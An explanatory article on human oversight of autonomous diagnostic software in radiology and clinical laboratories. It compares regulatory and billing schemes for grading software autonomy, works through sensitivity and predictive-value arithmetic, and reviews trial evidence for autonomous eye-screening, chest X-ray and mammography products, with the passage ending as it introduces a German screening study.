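# Human oversight of autonomous diagnostic AI in radiology and the clinical laboratory

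## What are autonomous diagnosis and human oversight?

Autonomous diagnostic AI is software that issues a diagnostic result without a clinician examining the case. In radiology, it usually reports that a chest X-ray or mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is normal, and no radiologist opens the image. In clinical laboratories, similar software sends out blood results that no person has looked at. Human oversight refers to the ways people keep control of these systems. It includes a regulator deciding whether a product may be sold and a radiologist reading an image before signing the report.

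Breast screening shows the appeal of autonomous diagnosis. Screening programmes read each mammogram twice, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells software for this work and so has an interest in the argument. In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for a product that reports some normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. By contrast, most of the computer-aided devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised are decision support tools, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

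### One chest X-ray

A family doctor sees a patient who has coughed for six weeks and orders a chest X-ray. Staff book the appointment, and a technologist takes the image, which goes to the hospital's digital archive. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes how the archive builds a worklist for each radiologist based on department policies and the radiologist's specialty. The radiologist opens the image, compares it with earlier ones, dictates the findings and a conclusion, and signs the report. The report goes back to the family doctor, who decides what to do next.

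The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, requires every examination to end in an official interpretation by a physician. Technologists and nurses should not interpret images even under a physician's supervision, and a draft that only the radiologist can see may already count as an interpretation, depending on its content. The College wrote these rules about staff, not software, and it presents the document as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care. The rules still show that a signed report in American practice means a physician has formed a judgement about this patient's image.

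Clinicians sometimes act before a radiologist signs the final report. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* notes that a radiologist may give a preliminary report so that colleagues can treat an urgent condition at once, and that clinicians outside radiology may open the images themselves through the patient's record.

Software can be used at nearly every step. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide the workflow into nine stages, from the choice of examination to follow-up, and find that research is concentrated on the later ones, especially image analysis and reporting. For the early stages, they cite a deployment across several centres that analysed 266,029 outpatient imaging orders, during which the share of orders in structured form rose from 34.6% to 67.3%. Mistakes in ordering can send a patient for the wrong scan, but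 a radiologist still reads the images.

The steps between the image archive and the radiologist's signature matter most for oversight. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one arrangement for CT scans. The archive sends each study to a server, which selects suitable algorithms and returns marked-up images and a summary of results. The radiologist checks the marked-up images, and a dictation command inserts the results into the report. An autonomous system would go from the archive to a released report without the radiologist's check.

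### One blood sample

The same doctor orders a blood test that includes calcium. A nurse draws the sample and labels the tube, a courier takes it to the laboratory, and an analyser measures it. The steps after that correspond roughly to the radiologist's reading. *Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019), a set of national recommendations for Croatia, recommends reviewing and confirming the result, as two independent activities, before releasing it. The reviewer compares the calcium value with the reference interval (usually the range that covers the central 95% of a reference population), with the patient's diagnosis and with any earlier result. In Croatia the person who then releases the result must hold a relevant master's degree or specialisation, a board certificate and a licence.

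The comparison with an earlier result, the delta check, has a simple formula behind it. Two readings from a healthy person differ a little because the analyser is imprecise and because the body varies. The smallest difference that probably means something is

√2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

where CV_A is the analyser's imprecision, CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both in per cent, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an invented test with 3% imprecision and 5% natural variation, the limit comes to about 16%. A larger jump suggests either that the patient has changed or that something is wrong with the sample, such as a tube from somebody else.

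Mix-ups of that kind happen before analysis, as do most laboratory errors. According to the review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, 62% to 68% of errors arise before analysis and only 13% to 15% during it. One of its examples is contamination of a sample with potassium-EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes, which produces a falsely low calcium result even if the analyser works correctly. A reviewer checking the final results can catch such an error only if it shows in the numbers.

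Lenicek Krleza and colleagues exempt results from the double check when software confirms and releases them immediately under preset rules, a practice called autoverification. A laboratory result can therefore reach the doctor without anyone approving it individually, which the American College of Radiology's rules do not allow for an X-ray.

### What imaging software does with a film

Suppose the patient's X-ray shows a faint shadow in the left lung. Computer-aided detection software (CADe) would draw a mark around it. CADe directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image and does not replace the radiologist's review, according to the US device classifications in the Code of Federal Regulations. Computer-aided diagnosis software (CADx) would characterise the shadow, for instance by scoring how likely it is to be cancer. The clinician still makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment.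 A combined class, CADe/x, both finds and characterises abnormalities.

Computer-aided triage software (CADt) changes the order in which images are read. If a film showed a collapsed lung, the software would alert a clinician that an urgent image was waiting. Under the federal definition, it may not mark the location of the finding, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology (2026)* reports that when a hospital deployed such software for CT scans of the lung arteries, the average time to a report on scans showing a clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The review also cites a simulation on chest X-rays in which the average wait for a report of a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the department added safeguards. Reordering the queue makes some patients wait longer, so even software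 that never issues a result can affect a patient whose film it wrongly ranks as unremarkable.

In autonomous reporting, the software reports a film itself and takes it off the radiologist's list. In the most common form, called rule-out, it does this only for films it finds normal, and a human reader reports the rest as before.

The word "triage" can be misleading. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, uses "computer-triage" for software that identifies normal scans needing no review by a clinician. This is rule-out, the opposite of what the federal definition of CADt describes. Vara also calls its rule-out product "Autonomous Triage".

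### Intended use and authorisation

The same algorithm could in principle run all of these products. A program that scores every film from 0 to 100 can show the score to a radiologist, use it to sort the worklist, or report every film below 5 as normal. The products differ legally in their intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what a device does, for whom, in which setting and with which user.

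The consultancy Innolitics reproduces one such statement from an FDA record for dental software cleared in September 2023. The software helps dentists detect dark areas at the roots of permanent teeth on one type of X-ray, and the manufacturer does not intend it to replace the dentist's complete review. A dental practice that let the software clear X-rays no dentist had read would be using it outside its intended use, however accurate it was.

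A regulator authorises a medical device by assessing the evidence and allowing the device to be sold for a stated use. Much of the detection software sold in the United States goes through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe the intended patients, the appropriate clinician, where the software fits in the clinical workflow, and what happens to a patient when the software is wrong.

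The evidence that makers must provide depends on how their software will be used. Makers of CADe and CADx software must show that readers perform better with the device than without it, and makers of CADt software must show that triage works, for example that clinicians reach urgent images sooner. The federal rules also require tests of the software on its own. A study showing that radiologists perform better with a program cannot establish that the program is safe without a radiologist, because the radiologists in the study may have been correcting its mistakes.

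### Three things that go by the name of oversight

Before an AI product is used, a regulator decides whether to approve it for a whole market, and a hospital then decides whether to switch it on. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* classes such decisions as "human-in-command", meaning that people decide when and how an AI system operates. Approval does not necessarily determine how closely people monitor the product afterwards. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* finds no specific human-oversight requirement in the European Union's medical device regulation, although the EU's general law on AI contains one.

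Case-level review means that a qualified person examines each patient's image, slide or result before its release. "Human in the loop" most naturally describes this arrangement. *Clinical AI in Radiology* uses the phrase to mean that professionals review the software's outputs, and correct them where necessary, before those outputs influence care. Other writers use it more loosely. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* applies it to arrangements in which people *can* intervene in a decision. A radiologist who is free to open any film the software has cleared, but opens none, would be "in the loop" only under this looser definition.

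In system-level supervision, people watch performance over many cases and can restrict or stop the system without reading every case. This is called "human on the loop". *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that act without prior human review while staff check some of the actions soon afterwards. Vara uses it for an arrangement in which monitoring software tracks each screening site and returns the site to full human reading, a step known as fallback, when the site's figures fall outside set limits.

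"Out of the loop" should mean that nobody reads the case and nobody watches the system. Few proposals go that far. Even the configuration that Poursoltan and colleagues label "automated" includes a way to pass difficult cases to staff and continuing safety monitoring. When an autonomous X-ray system is supervised, the radiologist is out of the loop for an individual patient's film but on the loop for the system as a whole. The phrases are therefore unclear unless the writer specifies whether they refer to the film or the system.

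These forms of control catch different errors. Approval can screen out a poor product, but it relies largely on evidence gathered before the product reached a particular hospital. A radiologist who reads the film of the patient with the cough can correct a missed finding for that patient, if the radiologist notices the shadow. Supervisors who see only monthly figures may discover that the system misses too many shadows, but generally only after some patients have gone home with a normal report.

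### How often a cleared film is wrong

Claims about rule-out systems are based on a few measures of accuracy. A hypothetical example shows how they are related. A hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 6,000 are abnormal and 4,000 are normal.

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the system flags. At 99.5% sensitivity, it flags 5,970 of the 6,000 abnormal films and wrongly clears 30. Specificity is the share of normal films that the system clears. At 40% specificity, it clears 1,600 of the 4,000 normal films and sends the other 2,400 to a radiologist, who would have read them anyway. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared films that are normal. The system clears 1,630 films in total, of which 30 (1.8%) are abnormal, so its negative predictive value is 98.2%.

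The system has a sensitivity of 99.5%, so it misses one in 200 abnormal films. A doctor who receives a normal report wants to know how many of the cleared films are actually abnormal, which is about one in 54. This rate depends on how many films were abnormal to begin with. The table shows how it changes when the same system is used on different patients.

| Abnormal films in 10,000 | Abnormal films cleared | Normal films cleared | Share of cleared films that are wrong |
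|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 | 0.14% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 2,800 | 0.53% |
| 6,000 | 30 | 1,600 | 1.8% |
| 9,000 | 45 | 400 | 10.1% |

A manufacturer could quote an error share of 0.14% from a clinic with mostly healthy patients, and a hospital with sicker patients could see a share thirteen times as high with the same software. Useless software can also have a low error share. If only one film in 100 is abnormal, software that clears films at random will be right 99% of the time. The share also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, since an abnormal film may show an old healed rib fracture or an early cancer.

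Developers can usually trade specificity for sensitivity, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence* (Lubin, Astles and colleagues, 2021) describes how some laboratories replaced blood-test alert limits derived from healthy people with limits suited to hospital patients. Specificity rose from 61% to 79%, which meant fewer false alarms, but sensitivity fell from 85% to 77% and negative predictive value from 98.6% to 97.1%.

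Accuracy can also fall after installation, when the patients, scanners or data connections change. If sensitivity in the invented hospital fell from 99.5% to 98%, the system would clear 120 abnormal films instead of 30, and the share of wrong reports among cleared films would rise from 1.8% to 7%. A department that never re-read cleared films would see only that the software was clearing 1,720 films in 10,000 instead of 1,630.

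## What separates advice from a decision?

A system is advisory if a qualified person receives its output, examines the case and decides before anything happens to the patient. It is decisive if its output settles a result, or the next step in care, unless someone intervenes. Autonomous reporting is the clearest example of decisive use. Accuracy figures alone do not show how much a system decides.

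Regulators, a medical association and individual researchers have published schemes for grading software between these two ends. The schemes measure different things, which can be shown by applying them to software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and moves suspected cases up the reading list. Aidoc's BriefCase is one example. According to the FDA record that Innolitics (2022) reproduces, it works in parallel with the ordinary reading of scans and sends the user a notification with a compressed preview image, which is not for diagnosis. Another record from Innolitics describes a similar product, NeuroICH, as "notification-only". A radiologist still reads every scan, so these products appear to give advice.

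### The regulators' grid

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. It sorts software by two factors. One is what people will do with the information:

- Software *informs* clinical management if it gathers information or sets out options and will not trigger any immediate or near-term action.
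- Software *drives* clinical management if it helps with diagnosis or treatment, triages patients or picks up early signs of disease, and so guides the next test or treatment.
- Software *treats or diagnoses* if its information leads to immediate or near-term action, such as giving therapy or detecting a disease.

The other factor is the patient's condition. In a critical condition, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. A serious condition is often curable and usually leaves more time. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment. Together the two factors determine a category from I to IV, with IV having the greatest impact on patients.

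| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A brain bleed is critical and triage falls under "drive", so the tool belongs in Category III. A small change of purpose would raise it to Category IV. One of IMDRF's examples of that category is software that analyses images for treatment decisions in acute stroke, where doctors must tell a blocked artery from a bleed before they give a clot-dissolving drug. An FDA document describes a triage product, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, that flags suspected cases of either. If a hospital gave the drug based on that flag, it would be using a Category III output for a Category IV purpose.

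The grid partly reflects the clinician's role. Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in Category IV, and software that only supplements the information a clinician uses to diagnose it is in Category III. But the seriousness of the condition can cancel out this difference. Category III also includes both a phone program that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper, with no clinician involved, and a brain-bleed alert that a radiologist follows up by reading the scan. The category therefore indicates how much harm an error could do, but gives little information about who makes the decision.

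IMDRF lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to spot a wrong one among the things that affect safety, but does not use them as separate factors in its grid. It presents the grid as a common vocabulary, not a regulatory classification. European law, for instance, has its own rule for medical software, Rule 11 of the medical device regulation. A later document, IMDRF (2025), covers risks specific to software and gives examples that link a product's features to its risks.

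### The American billing taxonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to report their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by the kind of output it produces. Assistive software supplies relevant data without deriving a score or classification, and a physician must interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software derives a score or classification that contributes to the patient's management but draws no independent conclusion. Autonomous software derives a score or classification and interprets it without a physician taking part at the time.

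The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician or other qualified professional must accept or reject. At Level II, the professional has a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, for example after an alert. At Level III, the software starts an action that continues unless a professional intervenes. Physicians then typically review the software's performance over many interventions.

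Ignoring a Level I system's recommendation has no effect, but if a physician ignores a Level II system's alert, the action goes ahead. A Level I system can therefore be advisory even though the AMA calls it autonomous. The AMA's earlier edition, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, was less clear. Its Level II software initiated management with an opportunity for override, but implementation "may require" a physician's action, so readers could not tell whether management would go ahead if the physician did nothing.

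The brain-bleed tool is hard to classify as assistive or augmentative. It flags suspected bleeds that a physician must check, which sounds assistive. But "suspected" and "not suspected" are also categories, and software that derives a category is augmentative. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants and reviewers wanted a clearer boundary between these two classes in particular. The panel has accepted 43 codes under the taxonomy, so the wording affects how doctors report and charge for a growing number of services.

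Software that reports a chest X-ray as normal is autonomous, but its level depends on which physician is considered the one deciding. The family doctor who receives the report can accept or reject its conclusion, which suggests Level I. The radiologist who would otherwise have read the X-ray has no part in the decision unless they step in, which suggests Level III. Appendix S does not require the deciding physician to have seen the X-ray.

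### The American criteria for decision support

American law draws a line for a different purpose, which is to settle what software the FDA regulates as a medical device. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

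1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

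Most diagnostic software in radiology and the laboratory fails Criterion 1, including programs that measure a lung nodule or turn an analyser's signal into a potassium level. The brain-bleed tool is a device even though a radiologist reads every scan, and so is software that reports X-rays by itself. The FDA distinguishes between the two only in its device classes and evidence requirements.

Criterion 4 is still useful outside its legal setting because the FDA has spelled out what a clinician needs to disagree with software. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics, manufacturers should identify the intended users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

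In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram based on the radiologist's written findings and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the training to assess the studies behind the recommendations. The program still fails Criterion 4 because the clinician cannot tell what information it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation for this patient.

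The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It expects urgency to increase automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A program that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre is a device, even though it analyses no image, because its directive is time-critical.

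The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. At the agency's March town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that the criteria had not changed. The agency had moved time pressure from its reading of Criterion 3 to its reading of Criterion 4. It had also decided not to enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

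The change gives more room to software that drafts reports. A program may now turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a clinician should review, revise and finalise. A program that derives the findings from the image still counts as a device. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey interviewed Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects the change to make many uses of large language models possible. He also warned that a model might generate a wrong recommendation that the clinician fails to catch.

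### Scales of autonomy

Other writers have borrowed from the car industry, where the engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts this approach to dental software. At L0 the clinician does everything. L1 software marks images or raises alerts, and L2 software makes recommendations that a clinician must explicitly approve. L3 software carries out a defined task after a clinician starts it, with checkpoints before any irreversible step. L4 software runs whole workflows within set limits and passes exceptions to people, and L5 software works without real-time supervision in a tightly restricted setting.

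Shujaat places the main division at L3, where software begins to act on the clinical environment instead of informing a clinician. The scale applies to each function separately, since one product can flag a finding at L1 and carry out another task at L3. Shujaat describes the scale as a conceptual framework without empirical validation or formal consensus.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published a shorter scale after a workshop in November 2025 and illustrated it with drugs for high blood pressure. At Level 1, a device displays blood pressure readings and the clinician decides on any change. At Level 2, the software recommends a change that the clinician must approve. At Level 3, the software tells patients directly to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only when a safety threshold is crossed. At Level 4, which PHTI regards as hypothetical,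 the software prescribes without clinician oversight.

The brain-bleed tool is easier to classify if each function is judged separately. The alert fits L1 on Shujaat's scale. Moving a scan up the list is harder to classify, because L2 allows no automatic changes and L3 covers tasks that a clinician has started and is supervising.

### Where the schemes disagree

The table compares the brain-bleed tool with software that reports normal chest X-rays. IMDRF explicitly names triage, and the FDA's examples settle device status. The other placements in the table are interpretations.

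| Scheme | What it grades | Brain bleed moved up the list | Chest X-ray reported as normal without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' grid | Use of the information and seriousness of the condition | Category III | Category III or IV |
| Billing taxonomy | Type of output and the physician's part | Assistive or augmentative | Autonomous, level unclear |
| US decision-support criteria | Whether the software is a device | Device | Device |
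| Dental scale | Authority delegated to the software | L1 for the alert, unclear for the reordering | L4 |
| Prescribing scale | Clinician's part in each decision | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3 |

The brain-bleed tool ranks near the top of the regulators' grid because an untreated bleed can kill, and near the bottom of the autonomy scales because a radiologist reads the scan. Both rankings suit their purposes, but a guideline that used the grid to set the amount of human review could require as much for an alert as for some automatic diagnoses. If it used only an autonomy scale, it could require more review for a harmless automatic measurement than for advice on which a life depends.

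There is a similar disagreement about laboratory software. IMDRF puts software that counts cells on digital slides in Category I, its lowest, reasoning that the count will not trigger near-term action. The FDA's guidance describes almost the same software, used to identify patients with low white blood cell counts, as giving a specific diagnostic output. The difference is in how the count is used afterwards.

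### Three hard cases

Triage software can lengthen the wait for patients who get no alert, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Suppose each scan takes ten minutes to read, and the second in line shows a bleed that the software has missed. Without the software, the report is ready after 20 minutes. If the software moves three scans from further back to the front, the report is ready after 50 minutes, and each further alert can add another ten. An alert that doesn't reorder the list causes the same delay if the radiologist stops to read the flagged scan. The average wait for urgent cases can still fall, as it did in the hospital that used such software for clots in the lung arteries.

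Draft reports raise a different problem, because a radiologist can sign one without checking it. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes vision–language models, which can produce text from images, and notes that early systems have written clinically acceptable draft reports under constrained conditions. One radiologist may open the images, compare them with the draft, correct it and sign. Another may sign after four seconds without opening the images. Both reports carry a physician's signature, and the software's intended use is the same, but in the second case the software has in effect issued the report. Staffing can make this likely. A department that assigns 600 drafts to an eight-hour shift allows 48 seconds for each, including the time to open the images.

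In breast screening, software can replace the second of two human readers. The review cites a simulation of this by Ng and colleagues, which used more than 280,000 mammograms from two countries. If the software agreed with the first reader, that result stood, and if it disagreed, a second person read the mammogram. This maintained screening performance and removed up to 87% of second human readings.

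A qualified person examines every mammogram in this arrangement, so it is not autonomous reporting, but the software decides which women get a second human opinion. Women are worse off if the first reader and the software both miss a cancer that a second person would have found. The first reader also needs to judge the image before seeing the software's result, because otherwise they may agree with the software only because they saw its result.

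Whether the software advises or decides depends heavily on its position in the workflow. In another screening programme, AI checked mammograms only after two readers had agreed not to recall the woman, and it sent suspicious ones to an arbitrator. This found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened. If staff had ignored every alert, each woman would still have received the two readers' result.

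### A test in three questions

A guideline can separate advisory from decisive use by putting three questions to each function of a system:

1. What happens to the patient if nobody acts on the output?
2. Does a qualified person examine the underlying image or sample first?
3. Does that person have the time, information and authority to disagree?

The question about inaction follows the AMA's distinction between recommendations that require a physician to act and actions that go ahead without a physician. The questions about time and information come from the FDA's Criterion 4. The question about whether anyone examines the image or sample closes a gap in Appendix S, which could count a family doctor as the deciding physician even if that doctor had not seen the film.

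A system is advisory only if ignoring its output leaves the patient's care as it would have been without the system, and the person who acts on the output has examined the case and can realistically disagree.

| Use | If nobody acts on the output | Who examines the image first? | Can they disagree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-bleed alert, for the flagged patient | The scan keeps its place in the queue | Radiologist | Yes | Advisory |
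| Automatic reordering, for unflagged patients | They wait longer | Nobody, before the wait begins | No | Decisive about waiting time |
| Drafted report, images read with care | The draft stays unsigned | Radiologist | Yes | Advisory |
| Drafted report, signed in seconds | The draft stays unsigned | Nobody | Not in practice | Decisive |
| Software in place of the second reader | No second person reads the mammogram | First reader | About the first reading only | Decisive about the second reading |
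| Normal chest X-ray reported by software | The normal report goes out | Nobody | No | Decisive and autonomous |

The two rows on drafted reports show why the default alone is not enough. In both, nothing happens to the patient until a radiologist signs, but in only one has a person read the image. The reordering row shows why the test must also cover patients the software did not flag.

It is hard to verify whether a reviewer could really have disagreed. A manufacturer can state that a radiologist will review every draft, and a hospital can repeat this in its policy, but neither document shows what reviewers do near the end of a night shift. If advisory systems face lighter rules, a hospital also has a reason to describe its reviews as genuine. A regulator could therefore reasonably prefer a test that requires only the product's label.

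Hospitals can check part of this from their own records if their software logs when radiologists open the images, when they sign and whether they change the draft. Suppose earlier testing found errors in 2% of drafts, and errors occur independently. The chance that 300 drafts contain no errors is then 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a radiologist who signed 300 drafts unchanged has almost certainly approved at least one that contained an error. A high override rate is harder to interpret, since it can reflect careful review, poor software or a radiologist who distrusts the software even when it is right.

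Reading times are similarly limited, because auditors can use them to expose a sham review more reliably than to confirm a real one. A reviewer who signs after four seconds with the images closed has not looked at them, but keeping them open for ninety seconds does not prove that the reviewer looked carefully. Auditors can check the information given to the reviewer against the FDA's recommendations before a hospital switches the system on. The reviewer's authority leaves fewer records, so auditors would have to look at working conditions, such as whether a radiologist must justify every change in writing or misses a productivity target by reading more slowly.

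## Which imaging systems report without a human reader, and on what evidence?

Regulators have authorised software to issue results without a clinician for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and screening mammograms. Each authorisation covers one question about one group of patients, and a person must handle everything else.

| System | Authorisation | What it may report alone | What a person must handle |
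|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore | United States, April 2018 | Whether an adult with diabetes, and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, has more than a mild form of it | Patients with a positive result, and patients whose images the software cannot grade |
| Oxipit ChestLink | European Union, March 2022 | Chest X-rays without abnormalities, when the software is highly certain | All other chest X-rays |
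| Vara Autonomous Triage | European Union, September 2026 | Clearly normal mammograms from organised screening | All other screening mammograms, and all mammograms of women with symptoms |

Both European products hold certificates in Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best if doctors find the damage early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR moves the test to the family doctor's office. A member of staff photographs each eye twice, and the software checks the image quality before it looks for disease. The result is either a referral to an eye care professional or a recommendation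 to test again in 12 months (Managed Healthcare Executive).

According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision, the software may analyse images from only one camera model. Its label warns that it does not detect other diseases, such as glaucoma. If it cannot grade the images, staff must retest or refer the patient.

The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider images with a different camera, along with a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded these without seeing the software's results. For part of the study, the researchers sought out people with high blood sugar so that more participants would have the disease.

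Among the 819 participants with usable results from both the software and the reference grading, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. IDx had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA. The lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was about 82%, so the true sensitivity may be below the 85% target.

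The software reported no more than mild disease in 581 people, but 25 of them, or about one in 23, had more. Most of the missed cases were less advanced. The software flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the experts also used the thickness scans, they counted 51 such participants, and the software had flagged 47 of them. Testing again after a year gives another chance to catch a missed case, if the patient comes back.

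Another 33 people received no result because their images were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. A clinic that treated the lack of a result as negative would have missed all ten.

Removing the human reader can also mean missing signs of diseases other than the target. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. An eye specialist looking for diabetic damage might have noticed these cases. However, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the diabetic disease that the same grading standard would identify.

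The trial measured the software's own errors under the intended conditions, which is the evidence an autonomous product needs. But experts also graded the participants' images, so the trial could not show what happens to patients over several years when no person grades their images. At least one author was also affiliated with IDx.

Newer systems do the same job. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Some of its authors work for the system's manufacturer. The maker of LumineticsCore has funded a study of a handheld version, LumineticsGo, at eight American primary care sites. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI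 system*, LumineticsGo needs only one image per eye, which covers less of the retina than the two images LumineticsCore uses.

DERM, skin-lesion software from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of suspicious moles and can rule out cancer without a dermatologist's review. Its patients already have a mole that worried them or their doctor, so cancer is probably more common among them than among people invited for routine screening, and wrong all-clears probably are too.

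### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink comes from Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that the imaging firm Sectra bought in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Before the software reports anything at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past films to estimate how many it could clear with high certainty. The company says ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting and claims a sensitivity above 99.9% in independent validations.

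Researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from emergency departments and outpatient clinics in the Copenhagen region. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that two thoracic radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the software's results, and a third settled their disagreements.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that software has exceeded 99% sensitivity at thresholds suited to autonomous use, but that its specificity at those thresholds was only 28% to 67%. In a hospital where 4,000 of 10,000 films are normal, software with that specificity would remove between 1,120 and 2,680 normal films from the worklist, or 11% to 27% of all films. If 8,800 of the films were normal, as in some outpatient services, it would remove 25% to 59%. Oxipit's range of 15% to 40% is therefore plausible,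 but a hospital with many sick patients could fall below it.

A British evaluation had a patient mix close to that second example. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested a different product, qXR, on 522 past films from family doctors and outpatient clinics, using the consensus of two radiologists as the standard. The main measure was negative predictive value, on which software that cleared films at random would have scored about 88%, because 458 of the films were normal. The other 64 films are too few to establish the sensitivity an autonomous system needs. Even if the software had flagged all 64, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 95%. Five of the seven authors worked for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

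Researchers also disagree about what counts as normal. An elderly patient may have old scars that need no treatment, and a patient who has just had surgery may have expected changes. Nash and colleagues found no consensus on such cases. Under a strict definition, the software can clear fewer films, while a loose one makes it look more accurate because missed minor findings don't count as errors. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having three chest radiologists sort films from two Dutch centres into five grades, from normal through clinically irrelevant to critical. Researchers can use such grades to distinguish a missed old scar from a missed collapsed lung.

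Even when a film is clearly normal, the report may need to recommend further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend one, but software that analyses only the image cannot.

In the Danish, British and Dutch studies, researchers applied the software to existing films that radiologists also read. Nash and colleagues also draw on a prospective study by Sridharan and colleagues (2024) of a chest X-ray triage system. Prospective studies can show how software performs on films as they arrive. To learn what happens to patients whose films nobody reads, researchers would have to release the software's normal reports and follow the patients, for example to see who is later diagnosed with lung cancer.

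### The German mammography study

To support its certificate, Vara cites its years of monitoring in routine screening and a German study called PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Stefan Bunk, the second author, is Vara's chief technology officer.

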